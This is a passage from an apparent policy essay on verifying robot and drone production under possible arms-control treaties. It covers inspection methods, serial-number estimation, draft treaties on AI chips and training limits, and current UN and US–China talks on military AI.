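Trade in key parts can give a rough estimate of output. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) describes leaked documents about a carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan that could supply 28,000 more drone bodies a year by 2029, a 78% increase, which implies current output of about 36,000 a year. Ukrainian military intelligence puts production of Geran drones at about 5,800 a month, or almost 70,000 a year. The estimates may cover different drones or periods, but they differ nearly twofold for one of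 the world's most closely watched weapons programmes.

Robot production would be harder to detect at a car or appliance plant, which has legitimate reasons to buy motors, magnets and circuit boards. If a plant makes 300,000 cars a year at 1.5 tonnes each, 1% of their total weight is 4,500 tonnes, the weight of about 64,000 humanoids at 70 kilograms each. A customs officer might not notice 1% more steel and wiring. Precision gears would stand out more, unless the plant made its own or smuggled them in, as Russian arms factories have done with machine tools.

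Export controls on parts also have gaps. According to Romanenko, China's new rules cover certain brushless motors and speed controllers but not servos, the motors that hold a set position and move the joints of many small robots.

Small machines may not need a recognisable factory. Romanenko explains that Russian workers often assemble FPV drones from compact kits in warehouses and scattered workshops, adding the propellers and warhead on site. Inspectors could miss a simple robot arm built the same way.

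### What inspectors could learn inside

Governments could exchange lists of every robot production line, with its location, products and capacity. A robot from an unlisted line would be evidence of a breach. The lists would be cheap to compile but would depend on honest reporting. A car maker could declare one shift a day and run three, or describe the robots as maintenance equipment for its own use. An appliance company could make arms at one site and legs at another, so that neither plant appeared to build robots.

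On-site inspectors could look for equipment that car and washing machine factories do not need, such as frames where finished humanoids practise walking. They could also compare the number of workers and deliveries with the declared output. With a day's warning, a plant's managers could move the frames and unfinished robots out, so inspectors would have to watch the gates from the moment they gave notice.

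A plant might also make only cars on the day of the inspection and switch to robots later. American car makers stopped civilian production in early 1942 and switched to tanks, engines and aircraft parts. A modern plant could store robot tooling and motors as "spares" and convert in weeks, so inspectors would need to count the tooling and parts as well as the robots, and return often.

Serial numbers give inspectors another way to estimate production. Suppose a country numbers its robots from 1 upwards and inspectors record the numbers on k robots chosen at random. If the highest is m, a good estimate of the total is

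N ≈ m + m/k − 1

With a sample of 20 robots and a highest serial number of 9,500, the estimate is about 9,970. If the government had declared 5,000, the highest number alone would show that either the declaration was false or the numbering was misleading. Allied statisticians used this method on captured German tanks in the Second World War. They estimated that Germany made 327 tanks in August 1942. German records later showed 342, while conventional intelligence had suggested about 1,550.

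Unlike the Germans, a government that signed a robot treaty would expect the numbers to be used in this way. It could skip numbers at random, or give hidden robots the same numbers as legitimate ones. Inspectors would catch a duplicate only if they came across both robots. A car plant could also leave the numbers off its robots and keep them in a warehouse.

Together, these methods would be much more likely to expose a secret build-up of millions of robots than one of tens of thousands. That would be reassuring only if robots multiplied slowly, because 64,000 robots would exceed a million after four doublings.

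### Draft treaties that count chips

Two detailed proposals for controlling advanced AI concentrate on computer chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would set up an international agency with a 15-member executive council.

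Both would ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. They would also require owners to use a monitored building for any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under the draft treaty, each government would list the chips in these groups, with serial numbers where available, and update the list at least every 90 days. The agency would watch chip factories and could inspect a suspicious site at 24 hours' notice.

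The main controls in both proposals cover chips, training and research, and do not limit robots or robot factories. The draft treaty's closest reference to either is a clause that lets the agency make exceptions for self-driving vehicles. But the treaty's definition of AI includes systems that act in the physical world, so its training limits would apply to large models that control robots. That could slow improvements in what robots can do without limiting how many a country makes.

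Some groups of robots might fall under the treaty by accident, because it counts all the AI chips in one place as a single group. If each robot's onboard computer had a quarter of an H100's capacity, a warehouse with 65 robots would exceed the threshold. Its owner would have to accept monitoring, even if the robots only carried boxes. A final treaty would need to specify whether it covers such robots.

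Chips are easier to count than robots because few factories can make advanced ones, and those factories depend on specialised equipment from very few suppliers. Scher and colleagues add that the chips are expensive and that frontier AI needs thousands of them, usually in places with large power and cooling systems. A humanoid can cost as much as an H100 chip, but more than 150 companies in China alone make humanoids, mostly from parts that have other uses. Each robot is also useful by itself, so owners can spread their robots across thousands of buildings.

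The draft treaty allows at most 20 surprise inspections per country each year unless the council votes to change the limit. If a country had 2,000 plants that could hide a robot line, 20 random visits would reach 1% of them. Inspectors would depend on satellite images, intercepted messages or whistleblowers to choose where to go. The treaty protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum. These provisions could be at least as useful for robot factories, because many workers would know what they were building.

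It also permits cyberattacks, seizures and even military action as a last resort against an illegal AI project. Governments would find that power harder to accept in a robot treaty, because a suspicious production line in a car plant might only be making car parts.

A partial agreement would bring limited benefits. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. Robot makers in a third country could also catch up, although they would need factories as well as software. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

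### What governments are discussing now

The main international talks on armed robots ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without binding rules. Governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The talks take place under a 1980 weapons convention, and any of its 128 member states can block a decision. A government that wanted to keep building robots could also veto a production cap negotiated there.

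Even a strong agreement on autonomous weapons would cover only part of the problem. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines them as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. According to ThePrint, the draft text discussed earlier in the year used a similar description. An FPV drone that a pilot steers to its target falls outside that definition, so a ban might not cover most of Ukraine's and Russia's drones. Unarmed humanoid robots and the factories that mass-produce them also fall outside it.

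Software can also change whether a machine falls within the limits. The Geran-4 has machine vision that can recognise and follow ground targets in the last part of its flight. If a person chooses the target before launch, governments could disagree about whether the drone selects its target. A software update could then let it choose its own targets, with no change that an inspector could see from the outside.

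The United States and China also agreed in September to start a dialogue on AI, with a meeting due by November, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They plan to share methods for testing AI and create a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

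Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this promise. China's state news agency reported more vaguely that Xi had called for AI to remain "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

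Neither version limits how many robots a country may build. A general could satisfy Bessent's version by approving an operation that a million robots carried out. Compliance with it would also be very hard to verify, because inspectors cannot see who made a decision in a command centre the way they can count machines in a factory.

The incident channel could do more for robot safety in the near term. Most humanoids come from China, so American officials may need Chinese help quickly if a hijacked update service sends dangerous commands to robots in both countries. Either government could warn the other without revealing its military production or giving up an advantage.
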